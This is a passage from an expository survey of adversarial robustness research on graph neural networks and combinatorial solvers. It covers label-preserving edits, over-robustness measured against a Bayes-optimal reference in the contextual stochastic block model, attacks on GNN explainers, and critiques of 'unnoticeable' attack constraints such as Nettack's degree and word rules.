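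They also used the attacks for *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from attacked examples. If an edit changed the correct answer but the label stayed the same, the model would learn a wrong answer. Sound edits avoid this problem, and in theory a sufficiently powerful solver can become robust to them without losing accuracy.

### Edits that cannot make the best solution worse

Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, use a weaker condition that doesn't require knowing the best solution even before the attack. Their method, ROCO, applies to neural solvers and to conventional ones. Let $c^*(Q)$ be the lowest possible cost for a problem $Q$, and $c_f(Q)$ the cost of the solution that solver $f$ finds. The edited problem $\tilde Q$ must satisfy

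$$c^*(\tilde Q)\le c^*(Q),$$

and the attack succeeds if $c_f(\tilde Q)>c_f(Q)$. The best solution is then no worse than before while the solver's own solution is worse, so the gap between them must have grown.

One of their tasks is scheduling, where some jobs must wait for others. Deleting such a dependency can't make the best schedule longer, because every schedule that was allowed before is still allowed. But it can make a solver produce a longer schedule. Suppose two machines have to run one job of four hours and two of two hours, and the second short job must wait for the first. A solver that always starts the shortest available job runs the long job alongside the first short one and finishes after four hours. If we delete the dependency, it starts both short jobs at once, begins the long job two hours later and finishes after six, although the best schedule still takes four.

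In the travelling-salesman task, the attack halves the distance from one city to another. In *maximum coverage*, the solver picks a limited number of sets to cover items of the greatest total value, and the attack adds items to sets the solver had not chosen. The table shows how much worse the solutions became in the smallest coverage problems and in problems with 50 jobs or 50 cities. Negative numbers mean the solutions improved.

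| Task and solver | Random edits | Reinforcement-learning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, shortest job first | −0.5% | 1.4% |
| Scheduling, critical path | 1.5% | 9.3% |
| Scheduling, Tetris | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Travelling salesman, nearest neighbour | −0.1% | 10.3% |
| Travelling salesman, LKH3 | −0.8% | 0.3% |
| Travelling salesman, MatNet (neural) | −0.8% | 2.2% |
| Maximum coverage, CBC | 2.3% | 30.0% |
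| Maximum coverage, Gurobi | −0.1% | 1.1% |

Lu and colleagues call Tetris the most robust of the three scheduling methods on problems of this size, although the attack lengthened its schedules the most. They rank the methods by schedule length after the attack, and Tetris still had the shortest schedules because its schedules were much shorter than the others' beforehand. The ranking therefore reflects the quality of each method's original schedules as well as its robustness.

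The results for CBC and Gurobi depend on a time limit, which is half a second in these problems. Both search systematically and would find the best solution given enough time, so the attack finds problems that slow them down. Lu and colleagues also report that Gurobi can lose over 20%. It lost at most 1.5% on ordinary maximum coverage, so the larger figure probably comes from a harder version they also tested, which adds a constraint.

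The weaker condition lets the best solution improve by an unknown amount, so the score can miss failures. Suppose two four-hour jobs have to run one after the other and the attack deletes that dependency. With two machines, the best schedule falls from eight hours to four. If the solver still produces an eight-hour schedule, that schedule is now twice as long as necessary, but the attack does not count as a success. The attacks that ROCO counts as successes therefore reveal real solver failures, but the measured loss can be smaller than the true loss.

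### Graphs with a planted pattern

In some graph-classification datasets, researchers attach a chosen pattern to a random graph, and the pattern determines the class. In the best-known of these, BA-2Motifs, each graph contains either a five-node cycle or a five-node "house", a square with a triangular roof (*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, 2026).

A house is a five-node cycle with one chord. Deleting the edge shared by the square and the roof turns a house into a cycle, and adding any chord to the cycle turns it into a house, so a single edge flip can change the class. Adding a chord leaves all five edges of the cycle in place, so forbidding the attacker to delete the pattern's edges does not guarantee that the label stays the same. That guarantee requires preserving the induced copy and ensuring that no new pattern appears elsewhere.

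This causes a problem in a three-class version from *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which removes one random edge from the pattern in a third of the graphs. If those graphs form the third class, one in six of the edited houses becomes the same cycle that defines another class.

High accuracy on BA-2Motifs does not show that a model recognises the patterns. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the message-passing network GIN classified all 200 test graphs correctly. The graphs have 25 nodes and 25.49 edges on average, as expected if each consists of a 20-node tree joined by one edge to a pattern with five or six edges. House graphs would then have 26 edges and cycle graphs 25, so a model could find the class by counting edges. Adding one edge between two tree nodes would make such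 a model misclassify the graph without changing the pattern.

Other datasets make such shortcuts harder. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* introduces a task in which every graph contains two houses and the label depends on the distance between them. GIN's accuracy rose from 62% with two rounds of message passing to 100% with five. An attacker can change the correct label by adding a shorter path between the houses while leaving both houses intact.

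### Attacks on a model's explanation

Planted patterns are also often used to test *explainers*, programs that pick out the edges that mattered most for a model's prediction. If the model has learned to detect a planted house, the explainer should return the edges of that house. A counterfactual explanation would instead give an edit that changes the prediction.

*Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021), an early paper, presents an attack that changes the prediction while evading the explainer, which can otherwise help an inspector find the edges an attacker has added.

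*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead tests attacks that try to change only the explanation while keeping the prediction correct. The task was to classify nodes, so the attack had to preserve the prediction for one node. The attacker could flip two edges but had to leave the originally highlighted edges in the graph and barely change the degree distribution. On a dataset of trees with attached cycles, the attack replaced 48% of the edges highlighted by the explainer PGExplainer, compared with 5% for two random flips.

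These rules protect the edges the explainer highlighted, which may differ from the planted pattern. If the explainer missed part of a cycle, the attacker can delete that part. Requiring a correct prediction does not prevent this, because the prediction is compared with the old label.

A changed explanation is also not necessarily wrong. The edit may have changed which edges the model relies on, and a good explainer should then highlight different ones. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) assumes that small edits that leave the prediction nearly unchanged are "very likely" to preserve the essence of what the model learned. A planted pattern gives a firmer standard, but only if the model uses the pattern. If the model counts edges instead, an explanation that highlights the planted house is wrong.

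Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, offer a certificate for both the prediction and the explanation. Their method, XGNNCert, works roughly as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns every possible edge to one of, say, 70 groups.
2. For each group, the method builds a smaller graph from the input's edges in that group. It then adds all possible edges from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not the input contains them.
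3. The model classifies all 70 graphs, and the majority decides. An explainer votes on the important edges in a similar way.

Each edge flip affects only one of the 70 graphs, so it changes at most one vote on the class. If the vote is 50 to 20, for example, 14 flips can at worst make it 36 to 34, and the prediction stays the same.

On graphs with planted houses, the certificate covers 6.2 flips on average and guarantees that at least two of the explanation's edges remain. The two-flip attack from 2024 changed 7% of the highlighted edges, compared with 48% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence.

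However, a house has only six edges, and deleting one destroys it. The voting argument does not depend on which edges the attacker flips, so the prediction guarantee also covers graphs that have lost the house. If the correct label depends on whether the graph contains a house, the guaranteed prediction is wrong on those graphs. The explanation can't be safe against all these edits either, because the explainer only highlights edges that are still in the graph.

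Li and colleagues assume that the attacker will spare the highlighted edges to avoid detection, but the attacker could still delete parts of the house pattern that XGNNCert did not highlight. XGNNCert often missed part of the pattern, since about 73% of the edges it highlighted before any attack belonged to the house.

### From artificial tasks to real data

The same study also used graphs of real molecules, where the pattern to find is a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms. An exact rule still determines the answer.

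| | Planted houses | Benzene rings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an ordinary graph convolutional network | 92% | 76% |
| Highlighted edges that belong to the pattern, PGExplainer | 74% | 55% |
| Explanation edges changed by two flips, V-InfoR | 48% | 84% |
| Explanation edges changed by two flips, XGNNCert | 7% | 1% |

XGNNCert did better than V-InfoR on both tasks, but by very different margins. An attack's success rate on artificial graphs is therefore a poor estimate of its success rate on real ones, even when both tasks have an exact rule.

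Without such a rule, it is also unclear which successful attacks cause real errors. When Dai and colleagues attacked models on citation networks, they had to use the second version of their indicator and allowed only one edge deletion, within two steps of the target paper. On Cora, trying every such deletion reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 70.7%. They considered it "highly possible" that the attacked examples were valid, but warned that deleting two or more edges might change a paper's true label. Even in one of the single-edge attacks they inspected, they called the model's mistake reasonable, because the deleted edge led to a large group of papers from the target's own class.

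## Experiments that infer the correct label from a model of the data

Researchers can generate artificial graphs by a known random process and calculate which class is most likely for a node before and after an edit. They can't do this with a real citation network, because no program can recompute a paper's topic after an edit. Gosch and colleagues used artificial graphs to measure how often an attacker with an ordinary budget can change the correct label, and how often graph neural networks keep their original prediction when it changes.

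### How the data model works

Their graphs come from the *contextual stochastic block model*, which adds nodes one at a time:

1. A fair coin flip puts the new node in one of two classes.
2. The node gets a list of features, here 21 numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around the average for its class.
3. The node gets an edge to each existing node with probability $p$ if the two are in the same class and $q$ if they are not.

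Gosch and colleagues generated training graphs of 1,000 nodes with $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$. A node has on average about 3.2 neighbours in its own class and 0.7 in the other, almost the same as in the citation network Cora. The mean features of the two classes lie $K$ standard deviations apart. At $K=0.1$ the features barely help to classify nodes, while at $K=5$ they are enough to classify 99.3% of nodes correctly without edges.

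The task is to classify one new node, given its features, its edges and the labels of the nodes already in the graph. Because the random process is known, one can calculate the probability of each class and choose the more probable one. This classifier is called *Bayes-optimal* because no other method classifies such nodes more accurately on average. It is a natural reference because its answer changes exactly when an edit makes the other class more likely. Edits don't change the class that the coin flip assigned, and the classifier can still be wrong about that class. At $K=1$ it is right for 91.7% of nodes.

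### One node by hand

The calculation is simple enough to do on paper. Suppose the graph has equally many nodes in classes A and B, and a new node has $a$ neighbours in A and $b$ in B. Then

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{A})}{\Pr(\text{B})}\approx 1.44\,(a-b)+Kz,$$

where $z$ is how far the node's features lie from the midpoint between the two averages, in standard deviations towards A.

The 1.44 is the weight of one edge. A neighbour in A is $p/q=4.2$ times as likely if the new node is also in A, and the logarithm of 4.2 is 1.435. The absence of the edge was slight evidence for B, and removing that evidence adds 0.005.

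For example, a node at $K=1$ might have three neighbours in A, one in B and features that are average for class A, so that $z=0.5$. An attacker then connects it to more nodes in B.

| Edges inserted | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 29 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 1.94 | 7 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.6 to 1 for A |
| 3 | −0.94 | 2.6 to 1 for B |

The third edge changes the correct label. Deleting an edge to a neighbour in A has the same effect as inserting one to a node in B, and Gosch and colleagues prove that no other kind of edge flip changes the label faster. It takes just two flips to change the correct label of a node with the same features and only one neighbour, which is in A.

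Informative features make the label harder to change. On average, the features contribute $K^2/2$ to the log-odds, as much as about a third of an edge at $K=1$, three edges at $K=3$ and nearly nine at $K=5$.

### How often an attacker can change the label

Gosch and colleagues measured this for many nodes by connecting each test node to nodes of the other class and checking whether the reference classifier's label for it changed. They generated ten training graphs for each value of $K$ and tested 1,000 new nodes on each graph. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose label changed.

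| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge inserted | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 edges | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| as many as the node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Accuracy from features alone* | *59.0* | *68.4* | *83.4* | *92.6* | *99.3* |

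The formula explains the 99.4% at $K=1$. Even if all of a node's neighbours share its class, its features must outweigh two edges to withstand that many insertions, and fewer than 1% of nodes have features that strong.

These budgets are small for the field. Attack studies often let the attacker change 5% of all edges, which in Cora means 263 flips, and the attacker may concentrate them on a few nodes.

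The table shows how many nodes have at least one label-changing edit within the budget, not the share of edits that change the label. For the node worked out above, almost every graph within three flips adds three new neighbours, and the label changes only if all three are in B, which happens in about one graph in eight. But a model that keeps its prediction under every edit within the budget also keeps it when the label changes. At $K=1$, a classifier that never changed its prediction within three flips would be wrong on 47% of the edited graphs in the experiment.

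### Formal definitions

Let $f$ be the model under attack, $g$ the reference classifier, $G$ the original graph and $\tilde G$ an edited graph in the perturbation space. All predictions are for one target node. The edited graph is an *adversarial example* if

$$f(G)=g(G),\qquad g(\tilde G)=g(G),\qquad f(\tilde G)\ne g(G).$$

The model was right, the correct label has stayed the same, and the prediction has changed. The edited graph is an *over-robust example* if

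$$f(G)=g(G),\qquad g(\tilde G)\ne g(G),\qquad f(\tilde G)=f(G).$$

The two definitions correspond to the two kinds of error in the earlier table of four outcomes.

A model that gives every node the same class has no adversarial examples but can have over-robust ones, so only a test for over-robust examples can reveal this flaw.

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many flips a model's prediction withstands. The usual count, which compares predictions with the original label, gives $R(f)$. A second count includes only the flips before the correct label changes and gives $R(f,g)$. Both counts are divided by the node's degree and averaged over the test nodes. The over-robust share is

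$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a model's prediction for the example node stays the same through four insertions. The correct label changes at the third, so only the first two count as real robustness, and the over-robust share for this node is 50%.

### How much of the measured robustness is real

One of the attacks in the study, *$\ell_2$-weak*, is designed to be poor at fooling models. It connects the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. The reference classifier is given the labels, so every neighbour in the other class counts equally as evidence. A graph neural network is given only the neighbours' features, and because these resemble the features of the target's own class, its prediction tends to stay the same.

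The study also used stronger attacks. Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, chooses flips by attacking a simplified substitute model. GR-BCD uses the gradients of the attacked model itself. The table gives the over-robust share at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the target's degree.

| Model | Accuracy | $\ell_2$-weak | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges (MLP) | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |
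| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| Graph attention network (GAT) | 77.6% | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Label propagation | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

No edge flip can change the MLP's prediction, so its score is what a perfectly robust model, in the usual sense, would get. Under the weak attack, more than a third of that robustness lies beyond the point where the correct label changes. The figures for the GCN and GAT are close to this.

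The same GCN's over-robust share falls from 30.3% to 7.6% when the attack gets stronger. A strong attack often changes the prediction before the label changes, which leaves less over-robustness to count. A low share under a strong attack may therefore only mean that the prediction changes too early, and is no evidence that the model would respond correctly to a label change.

The comparison with the reference classifier is also somewhat unfair, because the GCN uses the training labels to learn its parameters but doesn't receive them as input when it classifies a new node. At $K=0.5$ the features identify a neighbour's class only 59% of the time, so the GCN often can't detect that a new neighbour is in the other class. Some of its over-robustness comes from this missing information.

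### Label propagation as a remedy

*Label propagation* is an older method that supplies exactly this information. It uses known labels and edges but no features:

1. Each labelled node starts with a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. Unlabelled nodes start with zeros.
2. Each node's scores become a weighted mix of its neighbours' scores and its own starting scores.
3. After repeating step 2 many times (50 in these experiments), the method assigns each node the class with the higher score.

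It can be combined with a graph neural network by replacing the zeros in step 1 with the network's predicted probabilities. In the table, this reduces the GCN's over-robust share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% and raises its accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. Gosch and colleagues found that the combination often also improved resistance to real adversarial examples, as long as the edges mattered for the task.

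They also combined both kinds of robustness into one score. When edges mattered, the MLP with label propagation generally scored highest, and no ordinary graph neural network ever did. Adding known labels evidently helped more than processing edges in a more elaborate way.

Label propagation suits cases in which new edges signal a real change, such as an attacker taking over a social media account. It could do harm if the label is a fixed fact and the edges disguise it. For example, a fraudster who connects to many accounts labelled as honest would receive high "honest" scores from all of them.

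### Do weak attacks give the wrong ranking?

Most studies use the original labels to rank models by robustness. The effect of correcting these rankings for label changes depends on the attack. With Nettack and GR-BCD, the rankings stayed largely the same after correction, and only models with similar scores changed places.

The DICE attack connects the target to random nodes of the other class. Under this attack, the usual score always ranked label propagation as the least robust method by a wide margin, but the corrected score ranked it as the most robust for $K\le0.5$. Its predictions had changed because the correct label had changed, and the usual score counted those changes as failures.

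For real data, where this correction is unavailable, Gosch and colleagues recommend strong attacks adapted to each model. These attacks make the ranking more reliable, but they don't reveal over-robustness.

### Accuracy and robustness need not conflict

Some researchers have argued that models must give up accuracy to become robust. Gosch and colleagues prove that this is not so for classifying a newly added node, if robustness takes label changes into account. They consider a model that minimises

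$$L(f)+\lambda\big(\lambda_1L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2L^{\text{over}}(f,g)\big),$$

where $L$ is the expected error on unedited graphs and the other two terms are the probabilities that an attacker can find an adversarial or an over-robust example. The weights $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ can't be negative. The theorem states that every minimiser is Bayes-optimal, and so as accurate as possible, under three assumptions:

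- the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal;
- the models to choose from include a Bayes-optimal one;
- exact ties between classes have probability zero.

The proof starts with a Bayes-optimal model, which minimizes the first term, the error on unedited graphs. This model also agrees with the reference classifier, so it has no adversarial or over-robust examples, and the other two terms are zero. Any model that disagrees with it on a non-negligible set of graphs has a larger first term and cannot offset this with the other two, which are never negative.

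The result follows almost directly from defining the correct label as the most likely class, but it still shows that a conflict between accuracy and robustness can come from requiring the old label after the evidence has changed. It does not show that training will find the ideal model, or that common graph neural networks can represent it, which Gosch and colleagues leave as an open question. A related paper, *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025), calculates how far an idealised GCN falls short of Bayes-optimal accuracy on graphs from the same kind of data model, depending on how informative the edges and features are.

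Robustness alone is not enough either, because a model that always predicts the opposite of the Bayes-optimal class counts as perfectly robust. It is never right on an unedited graph, so it never meets the first condition of either definition.

### Evidence from citation networks

Real citation networks don't come from a known random process, so they have no Bayes-optimal classifier. Gosch and colleagues instead counted how many edges they could insert before a GCN changed its prediction. On Cora-ML, a version of Cora with about 2,800 papers, they connected each test paper to papers with similar features from a single wrong class. For papers with only one neighbour, they could insert a median of over ten edges before the prediction changed.

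In the artificial graphs, a few added edges were enough to change the correct label of such a node. If the same formula applied to Cora-ML, a paper with one neighbour could keep its correct label after ten added edges only if its text were about as informative as the artificial features at $K=5$, which alone give 99.3% accuracy. The GCN classified only 87% of the test papers correctly, even though it uses citations as well as text. It is therefore plausible that much of the GCN's robustness is excessive, although the formula assumes two classes and Cora-ML has seven.

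Adding label propagation made the predictions much less robust, while accuracy stayed nearly the same (86.7%). With only 20 labelled papers per class, as is common in practice, the GCN's predictions were even harder to change. On each of four datasets, papers with one neighbour withstood more than 40 insertions on average, measured for the wrong class that needed the most insertions.

Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust predictions are over-robust, but they have not shown this, because none of these measurements establishes when a paper's correct topic changes. If a paper's text determines its topic, a prediction that withstands 40 misleading citations is correct rather than over-robust.

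### People as the reference in image research

Image researchers can ask people for the correct label instead of calculating it. In the handwritten-digit experiments described earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people label the altered images. The results depended on the kind of alteration:

| Alteration | Images whose label changed, according to people |
|---|---|
| A program changes a limited number of pixels | 55% |
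| A program changes each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range | 21% |
| The same, up to 40% | 37% |
| People alter the image by hand, up to 40% | 88% |

The difference between 37% and 88% shows that a program's failure to change the label is weak evidence that the label cannot be changed within the budget. This problem does not arise in the block model, because the quickest way to change the label is known.

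Standard attacks can also change what people see, even if they aren't designed to. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained an image classifier that kept 73.7% accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the classifier. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the classifier.

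Leaving out the invalid images raised the classifier's score to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set, assuming they would correctly label every image that the classifier did. All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The label people give an image can also differ from the label a program was meant to produce. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) compares training on both kinds of label, using the most common answer from ten people as the human label for each of 500 images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large alterations that leave a model's answer unchanged, and notes that earlier work illustrated the gap between people and models in this setting only conceptually.

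### What the block model leaves out

Without human labels to check against, graph researchers depend on the data model, so its simplifications affect their results. In the block model, every edge is independent evidence of equal weight, but real citations can overlap in what they show. If a paper cites five articles by the same team, the fifth adds little evidence about the citing paper's topic. Changing the most likely topic could then take more edits than the formula predicts.

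Node degrees in this model are also more even than in many real networks. Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiments with a model in which a few nodes have very many neighbours, and found similar over-robustness. With this second model they could also test Nettack's rule that an attack must roughly preserve the degree distribution. Applying the rule made almost no difference to the over-robust share.

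With more than two classes, the attacker has to choose the new neighbours' classes more carefully. If ten new neighbours are spread evenly over five wrong classes, each class gains evidence from only two edges, which may not be enough for any of them to overtake the original class.

Graphs drawn from the block model also have almost no triangles. With these values of $p$ and $q$, a graph of 1,000 nodes and nearly 2,000 edges contains about 12 triangles on average. In a real citation network, two papers that cite each other often cite a third in common, and such a triangle may reveal something about their topic. The reference classifier gives triangles no weight, so these experiments cannot show whether preserving triangles would help preserve a real label.

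The experiments do show that preserving triangles need not preserve a node's correct label. In the block model, only about 1% of pairs of nodes from different classes have a common neighbour, so about 99% of the single edge insertions that count against a node's correct class leave the triangles unchanged. Requiring an attacker to preserve triangles would therefore make it only slightly harder to change the labels.

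### Later attacks that try to preserve the label

In *AHSG*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed an attack meant to preserve a node's class. They assume that nodes of the same class share the part of their GCN hidden-layer vectors that matters for their label. The attack mixes the vectors of same-class nodes in the proportions that most damage the final prediction, then searches for edge flips that produce similar vectors. After attacking graphs generated by the contextual stochastic block model, Yuan and colleagues checked the edited graphs and concluded that the attack preserves the class.

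That check does not cover Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML, the citation networks on which they also ran the attack. For these networks, the evidence that the label is unchanged comes from the GCN's own hidden vectors. But Gosch and colleagues found that GCNs, among other models, are over-robust, so these vectors may hardly change even if the attack changes the correct label.

Experiments can also use rules that come with the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) attacks models on datasets whose graphs are all trees and requires every edited graph to remain a tree. This excludes graphs that could not occur in the dataset, but an edit can keep the graph a tree and still change its correct label.

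## Attacks on real graphs whose correct labels cannot be checked

For most real graphs, researchers cannot recompute the correct labels after an edit or calculate which class is now most likely. Many studies instead limit the attacker to edits that roughly preserve a measurable property of the graph, such as its degree distribution, and call these edits "unnoticeable".

That word can stand for three claims: that a defender would fail to detect the edit, that a real attacker could carry it out, or that the old labels are still correct. Only the last claim determines whether a changed prediction is an error. It holds automatically when the label is a fixed fact such as fraud, and then the other two matter more. The last claim needs separate evidence when the label is a paper's topic.

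### Nettack's two rules

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, changes the edges of a citation network and the list of words that describes each paper. One rule limits the edge changes and another limits the word changes.

The rule for edges assumes that the degrees follow a power law, in which the number of nodes with degree $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. Such a network has many nodes with few neighbours and a few nodes with very many. The test compares the graph before and after the edit:

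1. Take the degrees of the $n$ nodes in the original graph that have at least $d_{\min}$ neighbours, and estimate the exponent as
$$\alpha\approx1+n\Big[\sum_i\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\Big]^{-1}.$$
2. Estimate the exponent for the edited graph in the same way.
3. Pool the two lists of degrees and estimate a single exponent for both.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood of the degrees, a measure of fit, with one shared exponent ($\ell_0$) and with two separate ones ($\ell_1$).
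5. Allow the edit only if $\Lambda=2(\ell_1-\ell_0)$ is below 0.004.

This threshold is strict, since two lists of degrees drawn independently from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. But the edited graph shares most of its degrees with the original, so $\Lambda$ starts at zero and stays there under any edit that leaves the list of degrees the same.

The second rule always lets the attacker delete a word from a paper. Adding word $i$ to paper $u$ requires

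$$\frac1{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\sigma .$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper, and $d_j$ is the number of words that occur with $j$. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the largest value the left side can reach for that paper.

For example, suppose a paper's only words are "Bayesian", which occurs with 4 other words, and "method", which occurs with 100. The largest possible value is $(1/4+1/100)/2=0.13$, so a new word has to score above 0.065. A word that has occurred only with "Bayesian" passes with a score of 0.125, while one that has occurred only with "method" scores 0.005 and fails.

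The word rule made the edits look more natural. Without it, the words Nettack changed most often included "david" in neural-network papers and "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models, although neither word occurred in those classes. With the rule, the words it changed most often in neural-network papers included "probabilistic", "probability" and "Bayesian".

However, probabilistic models are another class in the same dataset, so if the attack adds these words to a neural-network paper, they are evidence that it belongs to the probabilistic-models class. The rule favours words that fit the paper, and some fit because the two topics overlap. A natural-looking edit can therefore be more likely than an odd one to change the correct label.

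The rules barely hindered the attack. On Cora-ML, a GCN retrained on the edited graph classified 1% of the target papers correctly, down from 90%. When the attacker instead linked each target to random papers from other classes, accuracy was still 61%.

### Swaps that no structural test detects

Gosch and colleagues show that the degree rule does not ensure that labels stay correct. They take one edge within the first class and one within the second, and exchange their endpoints. This double-edge swap keeps every node's degree the same, so Nettack's test statistic is zero, but both new edges join nodes of different classes. Repeating the swap can turn a graph in which most neighbours share a class into one in which most do not.

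Some swaps preserve far more than the degrees. Suppose six biology papers form a ring and six physics papers form another, numbered from 1 to 6 around each ring. For every pair of consecutive numbers, including 6 and 1, we swap the endpoints of the biology edge and the physics edge. Each paper then has two neighbours from the other field and none from its own.

The edited graph again consists of two rings of six. In effect, the even-numbered biology papers have swapped places with the even-numbered physics papers, so every subgraph count, including the number of triangles, is unchanged.

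That edit takes 24 flips, but four can be enough to mislead a model about two nodes in a real network. Suppose a biology paper's only link is to another biology paper, and a physics paper's only link is to another physics paper. Swapping the endpoints of these links connects each single-link paper to the other field instead. The two papers have changed places in the graph, so all degrees and subgraph counts stay the same. The triangles themselves also stay the same, because an edge to a node with no other neighbours can't be part of a triangle.

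Lovász's theorem implies that an attacker who had to preserve all subgraph counts could only permute the nodes. This would be harmless if the label were a property of the whole graph, such as its number of triangles. But if each node has its own label, moving nodes to different positions in the graph is enough to change the evidence about their labels.

### Rewiring that keeps some of the degrees

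Published rewiring attacks usually preserve less than a double-edge swap. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents ReWatt, which moves one end of an edge. It deletes an edge between a first and a second node, then connects the first node to a third that was two steps from it. The number of edges and the first node's degree stay the same, but the second node loses a neighbour and the third gains one.

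Ma and colleagues argue that this disturbs a graph less than separate additions and deletions, and in particular that it should change the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix less. These eigenvalues reflect how easily the graph splits into separate pieces. In the graphs they successfully attacked from a Reddit dataset, the average number of separate pieces rose from 2.6 to 3.0, compared with 5.2 after the same number of additions and deletions.

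They did not report subgraph counts, although the two-step rule tends to create triangles. The first and third nodes have at least one common neighbour before the edit, and the new edge completes a triangle unless the second node is the only one. In the five-node graph used earlier, replacing edge 45 with edge 24 follows the rule and raises the number of triangles from one to two. So an attack can have little effect on one property of a graph while changing another.

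ReWatt attacks a model that classifies whole graphs. When it could rewire up to 3% of the edges, it changed the prediction for 38.7% of the test graphs in the Reddit dataset, compared with 21.6% for random rewiring. When it could choose any third node, it changed 42.8% of predictions, so the two-step rule made the attack slightly less effective. Ma and colleagues left out molecules because rewiring could make them chemically invalid. They considered subtle changes to social networks unlikely to create abnormal structures, but a graph that still looks normal can belong to a different class.

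*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to graphs with several types of nodes and edges, such as films linked to actors and directors. The attack pairs each deletion at the target node with an addition of the same type, so a film that loses an actor gains another. The target keeps the same number of links of each type, but the degrees of the two swapped actors change.

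Gao and colleagues chose this constraint to avoid detection, and tested whether it did. On a network of research papers, three rewirings per target made one model misclassify 84% of the papers it had previously classified correctly. After they added a separate classifier to detect attacked neighbourhoods, the attack's success rate was 65%.

They did not test whether the edits changed the correct class. In the film dataset, the class is the genre, and the usual version links each film to one director and three actors, so three rewirings can replace three of a film's four links. The film's real genre does not change, but the graph may now be better evidence for a different genre.

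### Degree assortativity and homophily

Two other measures describe which nodes share edges. *Degree assortativity* is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. It is positive if nodes with many neighbours tend to link to each other and negative if they tend to link to nodes with few neighbours. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposes measuring how noticeable an attack is by how much it changes this correlation.

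According to Gosch and colleagues, the attacks in that paper were very effective but changed degree assortativity by only a few percentage points at most, and by less than 1% on most of the datasets. Such small changes do not show that the labels are still correct. For example, if two edges each join a node of degree 1 to a node of degree 2, swapping their degree-2 endpoints leaves the assortativity exactly the same, whatever classes the nodes belong to.

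*Homophily*, the tendency of similar nodes to link, is more closely related to the label. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) measures it for each node as the cosine similarity between the node's own features $X_u$ and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big).$$

An attack counts as unnoticeable if the distribution of these values over the whole graph shifts by no more than a set amount. Because the measure uses features as well as edges, it can detect some swaps that leave every structural statistic the same. In the ring example, each biology paper would then have neighbours whose texts are about physics.

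The constraint was designed for *injection attacks*, which add new nodes. Without it, these attacks can create nodes with much lower homophily than any in the original graph. Gosch and colleagues note that attacks that only flip edges shift the homophily distribution very slightly, so the constraint barely limits them. Some injection attacks also satisfy the constraint easily. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* reports no large shift after an attack that attached existing users from other graphs, and for some models a larger budget raised the overall homophily.

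An attacker can also keep homophily high by linking a paper to others with similar texts but different topics, much as the $\ell_2$-weak attack does in the block-model experiments. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that in a large enough graph, such an attack can change the most likely class of a node with few neighbours while barely changing the graph's homophily.

### Triangles and clustering after an attack

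*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023) is one of the few studies of these attacks that measure triangles. It compares several graph statistics before and after two injection attacks. The triangle count rose as the attacks added more nodes, but in most cases only slightly, which the paper attributes to its very small attack budget. The paper uses these statistics as evidence that the attacks are hard to notice, but they don't show which labels are correct.

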